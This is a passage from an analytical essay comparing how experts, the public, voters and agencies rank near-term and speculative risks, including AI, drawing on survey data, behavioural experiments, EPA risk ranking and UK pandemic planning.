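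The panel's next survey, in May and June 2026, tested how far the danger depends on the speed of progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave these chances that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period:

| Progress in AI up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
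| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progress is slow. If progress is rapid, the share rose to 67%, twice the share of all other causes combined. These experts' ranking of AI therefore depends heavily on how quickly it improves in the next few years, which people can observe, as well as on the unobservable chance of disaster.

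### The MIT study of 24 AI risks

"AI risk" covers harms ranging from biased hiring software to human extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues at MIT and other institutions asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The experts completed up to three rounds between September and November 2025.

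The experts rated only risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that nobody would take new precautions, and once assuming that companies and governments would take practical, cost-effective ones.

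Without new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. They rated these five the most severe:

| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophic harm within five years |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% |
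| People using AI for cyberattacks or weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power and wealth | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

These figures look alarming beside the tournament's partly because Saeri and colleagues set a much lower bar for a catastrophe. They counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths. Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage in 2005, would meet the MIT study's financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues first set that threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial because some AI risks already cost more than that each year.

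The low bar may not explain the whole difference. The institute's 2026 panel also considered a single AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened, a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Together these imply about a 15% chance by 2031. The MIT experts gave a higher chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. But they could also count harm to democracy or privacy, and harm that built up gradually, so the two sets of answers are not strictly comparable.

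The average severity scores hide most of the difference between present and speculative threats. The averages for false information, which already does harm, and for an AI system's own dangerous capabilities, which have not yet caused mass harm, are only 0.05 apart. A risk that is certain to score 3 has the same average as one with equal chances of scoring 1 and 5, although a 5 could mean millions of deaths. The last column, where dangerous capabilities are well ahead, is more useful to a planner worried about extreme outcomes.

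The 18 chances of 10% cannot be combined in any simple way. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be about 85%. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for that combined chance, and warn that catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated. The categories also overlap. For instance, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a use of AI for weapons.

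Precautions lowered the estimates for every risk. The estimated chance of catastrophic harm fell to 7% for unsafe competition and to 12% for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm. It fell to 11% for inequality and unemployment, and stayed above 10% for concentration of power. The experts did not say which precautions they had in mind or what these would cost, so the results can't show where an extra million pounds would do the most good.

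The ranking also changed with the question. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity. Disinformation campaigns and the loss of a shared sense of reality entered the top five. This question let experts judge risks outside their own fields, and familiar dangers may come to mind more easily there.

### The World Economic Forum's two lists

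The World Economic Forum, which brings together business and political leaders, surveys a broader group. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, about 1,100 people from business, government, universities and civil society scored the severity of 33 risks from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. The ranking by average score differed greatly between the two periods.

| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
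|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation, such as sanctions and trade wars | 1 | 19 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Societal polarisation | 3 | 9 |
| Extreme weather | 4 | 1 |
| Inequality | 7 | 7 |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 24 | 3 |
| Loss of biodiversity | 26 | 2 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 30 | 5 |

The same people answered both questions, so a change of panel can't explain the difference. The difference isn't evidence of imminence discounting either, since respondents may have expected AI to do little harm by 2028 and a great deal by 2036. But a government that used only the two-year list would put AI near the bottom, even if its officials cared as much about harm in year ten as in year two.

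Geoeconomic confrontation was the only one of the 33 risks to score lower over ten years than over two. Respondents adding up harm over the whole period would have had no reason to score it lower, because the ten years include the first two. Many of them were probably imagining conditions in 2036 instead, but a planner would also want to know about the years in between.

The survey also asked which single risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. AI came eighth, chosen by only 4% of respondents, although it came thirtieth in the two-year ranking. A small, worried minority can raise a risk's rank when each respondent picks one risk, but it has much less effect on an average of everyone's scores.

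### How far to trust the numbers

People who think a threat is trivial rarely spend a career studying it, so experts on a threat are likely to be more worried about it than other well-informed people. Some panels add to this effect. Saeri and colleagues let experts nominate themselves, and only 163 of the 826 people they invited directly completed the survey. In the Persuasion Tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement has long treated existential risk as a priority.

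Superforecasters are also a selected group, since they earned their reputations mainly on questions about the next year or two, when dramatic change is rare. Expecting little change helps on such questions, but it could lead them to underestimate a technology that is improving quickly.

Few of these panels consist mainly of people who would have to respond to a disaster. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology and the Future of Life Institute surveyed national security practitioners about AI. *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey* (Verman and Karlen, 2026) describes the project as the first of its kind. These practitioners have experience making decisions under threat, but they may see AI mainly as competition between states.

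Counts of academic papers measure what researchers study without relying on their stated opinions. In one widely repeated count from 2012, papers about dung beetles far outnumbered those about human extinction. That suggests neglect, but searching for a phrase misses much of the relevant work. An astronomer who tracks asteroids or a biologist who improves vaccines may reduce the risk of extinction without using the word. Researchers also publish more where data are available, so paper counts tend to favour present threats, whatever researchers believe about the danger.

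Weather forecasters learn from their mistakes because they find out every day whether it rained. Nobody gets that feedback on extinction, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes this as a basic obstacle to using forecasting tournaments for such threats. If the century ends without an AI catastrophe, that result would barely favour the tournament's superforecasters, who gave it a 98% chance, over its AI experts, who gave it 88%.

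Small changes in wording can affect estimates more than the choice of panel. In a separate survey linked to the tournament, members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of percentages. One of the institute's staff thought the effect would be weaker among experts and superforecasters, who have more settled views or more practice with probabilities. Even if the effect were a thousand times smaller, it would still change estimates by a factor of a thousand.

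*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, uses a die to illustrate another problem. You know that one side has a star, and three others might. You could reasonably answer one in six if someone asks how sure you are of rolling a star, or four in six if they ask whether one could come up. Reporting both figures would show how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance and how much from chance. RAND's analysts had a similar reason for refusing to base their comparison on probabilities.

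Some parts of the rankings are more stable than others. The table compares extinction estimates from the 2008 survey and the superforecasters with Ord's estimates of existential catastrophe, which cover more outcomes and twenty more years.

| Cause | Oxford survey, 2008 | Ord, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.074% |
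| Natural pandemic | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |

All three put AI first and natural pandemics last, but they disagree about the middle of the list. Ord thought engineered pandemics were 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while superforecasters thought nuclear war was seven times as dangerous as engineered pandemics. Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk, but by these figures it is 100 to 1 for Ord and about 5 to 1 for the superforecasters.

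The tournament's organisers found that people who gave high estimates for one threat tended to give high estimates for the others. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous the world is in general, which affects the total budget more than the ranking of threats. A planner has better grounds for ranking AI above natural pandemics as a cause of extinction than for dividing money between them according to any of these percentages.

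## What experiments and voting data show about near and distant threats

People who rate a threat in a survey may be reacting to how soon it could strike, how well people understand it, how many people it could kill, or whether something like it was recently in the news. An experimenter can change one of these factors and hold the rest fixed. Election results add evidence about how people act.

### Delay

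Cropper, Aydede and Portney surveyed 3,000 households about saving lives now or later (*Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, 1994). The median respondent thought saving one person today was as good as saving six in 25 years, or 45 in a century. Those answers imply a discount rate of about 7.4% a year over 25 years and 3.9% over a hundred. Both are far above the 1.5% the British Treasury was using for lives in early 2026. At 7.4%, 1,000 deaths from threat B ten years from now would count as about 490, still nearly five times threat A's yearly toll.

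The wording of survey questions may create much of the preference for saving lives now over saving lives later. Someone who chooses to save lives today may simply doubt that a programme will still work in 25 years. When a researcher put the choice to 401 people in several ways, the implied discount rates varied widely, and with many wordings people showed no preference for the current generation.

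Impatience about money is also a poor guide to how people treat threats. Hardisty and Weber (2009), in *Discounting Future Green*, offered people hypothetical gains and losses that would occur immediately, in one year or in ten years. In all three studies, participants discounted gains more than losses, and losses of health less than losses of money or damage to the environment. Distance in time does seem to weaken empathy, though. In four experiments with 4,698 participants, people felt less empathy for somebody suffering in the future than for somebody suffering now, even when they expected the pain to be the same.

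People may not worry more about a threat when they are told it is closer. In an experiment with 2,440 American adults, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told separate groups that AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned or increase their support for a basic income, retraining or limits on automation. Hearing any of the three forecasts made people more worried about unemployment but did not increase their support for any of the policies. Respondents may not have believed the early dates, and an experiment that used a single message can't rule that out.

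The type of harm could matter more than how soon it comes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, but that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern. It is easier to imagine losing one's own job in 2035 than dying in an extinction in 2030, even though the extinction would come sooner.

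### Unknown odds and large numbers

People's dislike of unknown probabilities is less general than Ellsberg's two-urn example, the usual evidence for it, suggests. Stephen Dimmock and colleagues (2016) gave more than 3,000 Americans a similar choice and found that 52% preferred the known odds, 38% preferred the unknown ones and 10% were indifferent. Martin Kocher, Amrei Lahno and Stefan Trautmann (2018) varied the bets in experiments with more than 500 people. Participants showed the usual aversion when they had a moderate chance of winning money, but were neutral or even preferred the unknown odds when the bets involved losses or low probabilities.

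A speculative threat is usually an unlikely loss, so the urn experiments are weak evidence of how people will treat one. Somebody who prefers unknown odds of a loss to known odds might pay less to eliminate B than A. But these bets were for modest sums, and nobody has shown that people's attitudes to them apply to catastrophes.

The evidence that people neglect scale is stronger. B could kill 10,000 times as many people at once as A, but people's willingness to help hardly rises with the number in need. Maximilian Maier, Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2023) ran four experiments in which they asked about 2,000 participants what they would give to help one person, and then what they would give to help a group. This technique is meant to make donors think about numbers, but participants still offered no more for large groups than for small ones.

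Judgements about extinction are harder to interpret. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) asked British adults to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most agreed that extinction was the worst, but only 23% of that majority thought the step from 80% to everybody was worse than the step from nobody to 80%. The majority's answer is consistent with counting deaths, because the first step kills four times as many living people as the second. The second is worse only if one includes the generations who would never be born. When the researchers told another group that survivors would go on to a very long and good future, the share rose to 77%.

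### Recent and vivid events

Justin Gallagher (2014) found in flood-insurance records from across the United States that the number of policies in a community rose by about 9% in the year after a flood. The number then fell back to its old level over roughly a decade, although the river was as likely to flood as before. In places that had stayed dry but shared a television market with the flooded ones, take-up rose by a third as much. News coverage seems to have led some people to buy insurance, since residents of the dry places could learn little about their own risk from the flood itself.

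Other famous results about vividness have held up less well. In a 2007 study, people gave more money when they read about one named child than when they read statistics about millions. Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the experiment in 2023 with about 1,000 people and found no such effect.

Living through a disaster does not reliably make people want protection from the next one. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports a study in which people in fire-prone and hurricane-prone areas were no more willing than others to support spending on preparedness. The researchers attributed this to people's lack of information about what such spending achieves.

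### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes in more than 3,000 counties across the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They tracked changes within each county, so permanent differences between counties could not explain the results. They also controlled for each county's previous vote, because relief money tended to go to places that already supported the president's party.

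| | Relief after disasters | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Average federal spending a year, 1985–2004 | $3.05 billion | $195 million |
| Effect on the vote for the president's party | Up 0.77 percentage points when spending rises from $1 to $10 a person | None detected |
| Effect on later damage | None detected | About $7 less damage per dollar within one election cycle |

The last figure comes from comparing damage with earlier preparedness spending. A 1% increase in that spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Nationally, that meant spending $6.7 million to prevent $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 of damage prevented per dollar spent. Flood walls outlast one cycle, so Healy and Malhotra also counted the later benefits, assuming 4% interest and 6% wear a year, and estimated a total of about $15 per dollar.

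Neither number is precise. Given the statistical error, the $7.37 could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13, though even the low end is more than the dollar spent. Both numbers are also averages, so with diminishing returns the next dollar would prevent less.

A president who wants to win elections has little reason to spend on disaster preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that about $27,000 of relief spending wins one extra vote, while spending on preparedness, such as levees, wins none. They also estimated that spending another $1 per person on preparedness around 2000, $291 million in all, would have left the country about $4 billion better off. Politicians might have spent that money if preparedness had won them even an eighth as much credit as relief.

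Healy and Malhotra's tests suggest an explanation other than voters discounting the future, although people often cite their study as proof that voters do. Voters rewarded relief given early in a presidential term about as much as relief given just before the election. They gave no credit for preparedness projects that began and ended within one term, or for the largest projects. Relief won votes when it was paid directly to individuals, but relief that benefited a whole community, such as clearing debris, had no detectable effect. Voters may therefore have been rewarding cheques rather than speed. The study could not test whether cheques for preparedness would work as well, because only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals.

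The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* disputes this finding. It argues that legislators underestimate the demand for preparedness and could win votes by meeting it. Both findings could be right if people value protection when somebody describes it to them but don't notice it when they vote.

A large enough disaster can make voters notice a threat for a while. Experts called the flood defences of California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, and the next year 64% of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, including majorities in counties that would gain little from it. In New Orleans, 30% of residents in late 2006 named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named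 flood protection as their top concern, though some of the fall is probably because the questions differed.

### Whether extinction headlines crowd out present harms

The 2023 *Nature* editorial that Price answered assumed that talk of an AI doomsday draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to individual readers in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were mostly Americans, with some Britons. They read five news items about either AI as an existential threat, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely that outcome was within ten years, or how large its impact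 would be.

The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, ratings of the impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points out of ten, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the larger third experiment, they rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. People in every group of that experiment thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

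The ratings don't rule out distraction in how limited time and money are allocated. A participant can give both dangers nine out of ten, but a minister with time for one bill, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose. *Nature*'s complaint was partly about those choices. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, accepts the result for individuals but lists the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions. Reading five headlines once is also a weak substitute for years of news coverage.

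### Ranking risks in groups

If people's first reactions depend on wording and news coverage, a government that wants to know the public's priorities could give people better information and time to think. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, including Granger Morgan and Keith Florig, developed a method for this. Experts write a short summary sheet for each risk, covering such things as average deaths, the worst single event, economic damage and how well scientists understand the risk. Groups of lay people then work rather like juries, according to the team's outline in EPA's *Grantee Research Project Results*.

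Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the risks, then ranks the attributes by importance. The organisers use the attribute rankings to calculate a second ranking of the risks. Participants consider why the two risk rankings differ, agree on a ranking as a group, and then rank the risks alone again, which they can do differently from the group.

The method's first tests used invented dangers at an imaginary school. In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001), 218 professional risk managers ranked these dangers and often agreed on the order even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered. In *Ecological Risk Ranking* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2004), 23 lay people used the method to rank ten health and environmental hazards. *Risk Ranking* repeated the exercise with five groups in China. In 2012, another 26 Americans in three groups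 ranked ten threats to homeland security. The table shows the average correlation between participants' rankings, where 1 means everyone chose the same order.

| Participants | First ranking | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Risk managers, school hazards | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Lay Americans, environmental hazards | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Chinese participants, environmental hazards | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Homeland security, group 1 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
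| Homeland security, group 2 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Homeland security, group 3 | 0.15 | 0.54 |

Agreement rose every time, though in the second homeland-security group the rise was small enough to be due to chance. In the homeland-security workshops, participants' final rankings followed the group's decision nearly twice as closely as they followed their own first attempts. Participants may have learned from one another, or they may have given in to the group. They said they had felt free to dissent, but people don't always know when they have given in.

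*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compared this kind of ranking, made through group discussion, with a nationally representative survey and found it better informed, with fewer signs of bias. The comparison can't separate the effect of discussion from that of reading the sheets. Hurricane Sandy struck between the first and second workshops, but the later groups did not rank hurricanes significantly higher than the first had. With so few participants, only a large effect would have been statistically significant.

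When the homeland-security groups ranked 17 attributes by importance, they put the quality of scientific understanding and the overall uncertainty among the bottom three, well below the number of deaths. They did not rank a threat lower simply because experts knew little about it. But they disagreed about the most speculative threat, a nuclear explosion set off by terrorists, which the three groups ranked first, third and sixth out of ten. Some participants argued that no terrorist had ever used a nuclear weapon, and others that weapons always spread in the end. They could not settle the matter from the summary sheet, because its estimates for that threat had the widest range of all.

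The groups agreed much more about familiar dangers, and on average they ranked pandemic influenza, hurricanes and earthquakes highest. The Department of Homeland Security's strategic review at the time listed six main drivers of risk. Four concerned terrorism, and only one concerned natural disasters.

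## Past rankings compared with measured risk and later disasters

The Department of Homeland Security's list differed from the one informed citizens drew up, but that doesn't show which list was closer to the real danger. One way to test this is to compare what an organisation works on with a separate estimate of the harm. Another is to look at later disasters, though they are easy to misread.

### The Environmental Protection Agency's audit of itself

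In 1986 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked roughly 75 of its managers and experts to compare the problems the agency might work on. They published the results in February 1987 as *Unfinished Business*. *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (Morgenstern, 1987) explains the method. The staff divided the field into 31 problems, such as pesticide residues on food, abandoned waste sites and global warming. Over nine months, four groups ranked the problems separately by cancer risk, other health risks, ecological damage, and "welfare" effects such as damaged materials and poor visibility.

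They had hoped to rely mainly on data but had to use much more judgement than they expected. For example, they had reasonably good figures for about 30 hazardous air pollutants, which together posed a moderately high risk to health. Hundreds or thousands of other chemicals might belong in the same category, but they had almost no data on most of them. The 30 could have been a small part of the problem, or the worst of it if earlier researchers had studied the most dangerous chemicals first.

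The table compares some of the staff's estimates with the agency's effort and with national opinion polls.

| Problem | Risk estimated by staff | EPA effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air pollution, including radon | High for health | Low | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Low | Medium |
| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare, low for health | Low | Low |
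| Accidental releases of toxic chemicals | Fairly high | Low | High |
| Hazardous waste sites, active and abandoned | Medium or low | High | High |

Except on chemical accidents, the EPA's effort followed public concern more closely than it followed its staff's risk estimates. The agency did little about global warming, which was a slow and uncertain threat in 1987, but it also did little about radon and workplace chemicals, which were already harming people. Distance in time therefore doesn't explain the pattern.

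The law explains more, because Congress had passed a separate statute for each problem as the public noticed it, with deadlines the agency had to meet whatever else it thought urgent. Uneven evidence made this worse. Morgenstern observed that managers of an established programme can use its monitoring data and engineering studies to justify more spending, while managers of a programme for an emerging problem struggle to do so because nobody has collected the data yet.

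A mismatch between effort and risk isn't necessarily a mistake. The staff estimated the risk that remained under existing controls, so a problem could rank low because the agency was controlling it well. Morgenstern thought this was true of water pollution from factories and towns, where cutting the effort might bring the danger back, but not of waste sites, which seemed to pose little risk even though nobody had yet spent much on controlling them.

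The staff also left out the cost of reducing each risk. Morgenstern suspected that the first money spent on a neglected problem would achieve more than extra money for waste sites, but he had no analysis to prove it. The case that the agency misallocated its money is still fairly good, because the staff used information the agency already had.

### What the EPA did with the ranking

In 1989 a new head of EPA asked its Science Advisory Board to check the work. The board's committee of 39 outside specialists published *Reducing Risk* (1990), which confirmed that spending bore little relation to risk. Its first recommendation was to direct effort to where the agency could reduce risk most, which isn't always where the risk is largest.

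Congress still controlled most of the money. GAO's *Environmental Protection* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, noted that the EPA needed formal approval to move more than $1 million between programmes. It also cited a forecast that the yearly cost of cleaning up abandoned waste sites and related work would rise from $683 million in 1987 to over $8 billion by 2000, even though the agency's own experts had ranked the problem fairly low.

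Around 2000 the EPA told the Senate that it did not set priorities mechanically from risk rankings and probably never would. It used them for narrower decisions, such as the order in which to regulate 174 types of toxic air pollution sources, and during the 1990s it spent about $1 million a year helping states, towns and tribes make their own rankings. The rankings seem to have changed choices within programmes more than how money was divided between programmes.

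Some critics doubted that they should do more. Shifrin, in *Not by Risk Alone*, described risk-based budgeting as an attempt to put traditional budget arguments into scientific language. Those arguments would continue because no problem in the staff's results ranked high for all four kinds of harm, so anyone who wanted a single list had to decide how much a damaged wetland matters compared with a case of cancer.

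### The cost of saving a year of life

Tammy Tengs and colleagues at Harvard examined the cost of the remedies, which the EPA's staff had left out. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995) compiled published estimates for 587 ways to prevent early deaths in the United States. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical treatment, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

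Tengs and John Graham then asked how many more people the same money could save. They had national figures for 185 of the measures, and asked experts how widely each was used. According to Tengs's 1997 summary for the NCPA, an American think tank, the measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same sum on the most cost-effective of them would have saved 1,230,000 years. For example, screening black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, but a fifth of them went unscreened. A rule on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants was fully enforced, at $5.4 million per year of life saved.

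The extra 638,000 years are equivalent to about 60,000 lives a year. Graham called the loss "statistical murder", and many people blamed government regulation for it. The legal scholar Heinzerling attacked both the data and that conclusion in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002).

Heinzerling's most damaging finding was that 79 of the 90 environmental measures had never taken effect. The EPA had rejected or never proposed most of them, often because they cost too much, and a court had overturned 21 bans on asbestos products. Canceling rules that had never taken effect would free no money for sickle cell screening. Tengs had told the Senate that the study treated only 20 of the 185 measures as completely unused, so it must have counted at least 59 environmental rules as partly or fully in force when they weren't. Tengs suggested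 that companies might have taken some of the steps voluntarily, but Heinzerling found this implausible for measures that cost companies so much and earned them nothing.

Her objection weakens the result but doesn't overturn it. The 139 government regulations in the data accounted for only $4.11 billion, or 19% of the total. Even if none of that money was really available, the ideal plan would lose at most 19% of the years of life it saves, because it funds the best measures first. It would still save at least about 994,000 years, 400,000 more than the actual pattern of spending.

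Heinzerling raised other problems with the cost data. Some measures appeared more than once with very different estimates, such as $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life for the same controls on arsenic from glass plants. The studies left out non-fatal illness and damage to nature, which many environmental rules exist to prevent. They also discounted future years of life by 5% a year, so a cancer death thirty years away counted for less than a quarter as much as a death today. Without that discount, a toxin control that prevented such deaths would look about four times as cost-effective. This would narrow the gap with medicine but not close it, because the median toxin control cost nearly 150 times as much per year of life as the median medical measure.

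Tengs (2002), in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, answered each criticism. Heinzerling (2002), in *Reply to Dr. Tengs’ Response*, said her main aim was to dispel the idea that regulation was killing 60,000 people a year. Tengs's figures support her on this. Moving money from worse regulations to better ones would have saved 117,000 years of life, less than a fifth of the total gain. By Heinzerling's account, over half the gain lay in medicine.

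The studies show that good data don't guarantee good allocation, since officials and doctors were passing over cheap, well-tested ways to save lives. They can't show whether speculative threats received too few resources. Tengs's team could include a measure only if somebody had already estimated its costs and benefits, which excludes most defences against disasters that have never happened.

### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

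British officials ranked pandemic influenza at or near the top of the public risk register from its first edition in 2008 until Covid-19, but were still badly prepared for a pandemic. In the reasonable worst-case scenario for influenza, half the population would fall ill and hundreds of thousands would die. The register listed other new infectious diseases separately, and The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* reports that officials expected an outbreak of one of these to kill no more than about 200 people in the UK.

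| | Deaths in the UK | Impact score on the register's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza scenario | Hundreds of thousands | 5 |
| New infectious disease scenario | About 200 | 3 |
| Covid-19 | More than 200,000 | 5 |

The British government took pandemics seriously, but its plan was for influenza. In the 2011 strategy, officials assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so they concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the deaths. Britain had a stockpile of antiviral drugs that did nothing against a coronavirus, and no system ready for testing and tracing on a national scale. Some of the work did carry over, such as a draft law on pandemic influenza that officials adapted into the Coronavirus Act of 2020.

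The low estimate for other diseases came from SARS, a coronavirus that killed nearly 800 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. Health workers contained it within months, partly because patients were seldom very infectious until they were clearly ill. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* sets out the scenarios that officials used in 2014, 2016 and 2019. The Inquiry called the choice of SARS as a template "a significant error", because planners took it to mean that a new disease other than influenza would not spread easily enough to cause a pandemic. Its chair, Baroness Hallett, said in the *Chairs statement M1* (2024) that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

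### What officials could have known before 2020

The error was less obvious before Covid-19 than it looks now, because the evidence supported treating influenza as the most likely cause of the next pandemic. Influenza had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, while SARS and MERS, the only coronaviruses known to cause severe disease, had spread poorly between people outside hospitals.

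But the evidence did not justify treating the alternative as almost harmless. Four other coronaviruses cause common colds worldwide, so scientists knew that members of the family could spread easily. The single official scenario, based on past outbreaks, gave no weight to a new disease that could do the same. If an official in 2015 had given only a 5% chance that the next new disease would spread like influenza and kill 200,000 people in Britain, that possibility alone would have added 10,000 expected deaths, fifty times the toll in the official scenario.

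South Korea learned more than Britain did from an earlier coronavirus. After MERS infected 186 people in South Korea in 2015, its government prepared to approve tests quickly and trace contacts. Fewer than 1,000 South Koreans died of Covid-19 in 2020, compared with more than 70,000 people in Britain. Better plans can't account for the whole gap, because the two countries differed in many other ways. Britain had also had only a handful of imported MERS cases and knew of the disease mainly through reports from abroad, although British officials did rehearse a MERS outbreak in 2016.

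The most telling failure involves contingency plans that may never have existed. According to the Herald, British risk assessments from 2008 to 2019 repeatedly referred to plans for an outbreak like SARS. The Inquiry asked the government for them several times and received no evidence of them, and Hallett was "not therefore satisfied that such plans ever existed". Anybody could have checked this in 2010 or 2015 by asking to see the plans, and a lack of plans would have been a failure even if no new coronavirus had appeared.

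Hallett also blamed poor public health, hospitals that were near capacity in normal times, and a "labyrinthine" set of emergency-planning bodies, so a better scenario would not have been enough by itself. More spare hospital capacity would have helped against influenza, a coronavirus or almost anything else.

### How British planners responded

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments assess a wider range of scenarios for each risk instead of relying on a single worst case. It also recommended that the Cabinet Office, rather than one lead department, take charge of preparing for emergencies that affect the whole country, and that an independent statutory body advise on preparedness. The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, called the independent body the most important of her ten recommendations.

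In its January 2025 response, the UK government said it had opened the national risk assessment to more outside challenge, set up a single Cabinet committee for resilience and designed a national programme of exercises. Ministers accepted the need for independent advice but did not commit to the new body, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*.

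The register's pandemic entry no longer assumes influenza, which corrects the mistake of tying the plans to one virus. But the change came after the disaster, so it is little evidence of whether officials would now notice a similar gap in their plans for a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

### American security spending after 2001

A shock can also push a threat too far up the list. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, and letters containing anthrax killed five more that autumn. John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, calculated in a 2011 book that Americans were by then spending about $75 billion a year more on homeland security than before the attacks. This increase was nearly 400 times the $195 million a year that the federal government had been spending on disaster preparedness. Each dollar spent on preparedness appears to have prevented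 about $7 of damage.

Jihadist attackers killed roughly 100 people in the United States over the next two decades. Defenders of the spending say the toll was low because the spending worked. Their argument resembles Morgenstern's point about water pollution, but it is harder to check because nobody can count the attacks that terrorists abandoned, whereas engineers can measure what a factory would discharge without its filters.

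| Large attacks without the programme | Share the programme stops | Yearly chance that remains | Chance of 20 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in five years | Nine in ten | 2% | 67% |
| One in fifty years | None | 2% | 67% |
| One in five years | None | 20% | 1% |

Twenty years without an attack would nearly rule out the combination of a serious threat and a useless programme. But that record could result from either a programme that prevents nearly every attack or a rare threat that the programme does nothing about.

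We can still ask how much the programme would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost. Mueller and Stewart put the full cost of 11 September, including economic damage, at about $200 billion. In the first row, the programme lowers the yearly chance of such an attack from 20% to 2%, which is worth $36 billion a year. That is less than half of the $75 billion cost, even with a frequent threat and a very effective programme.

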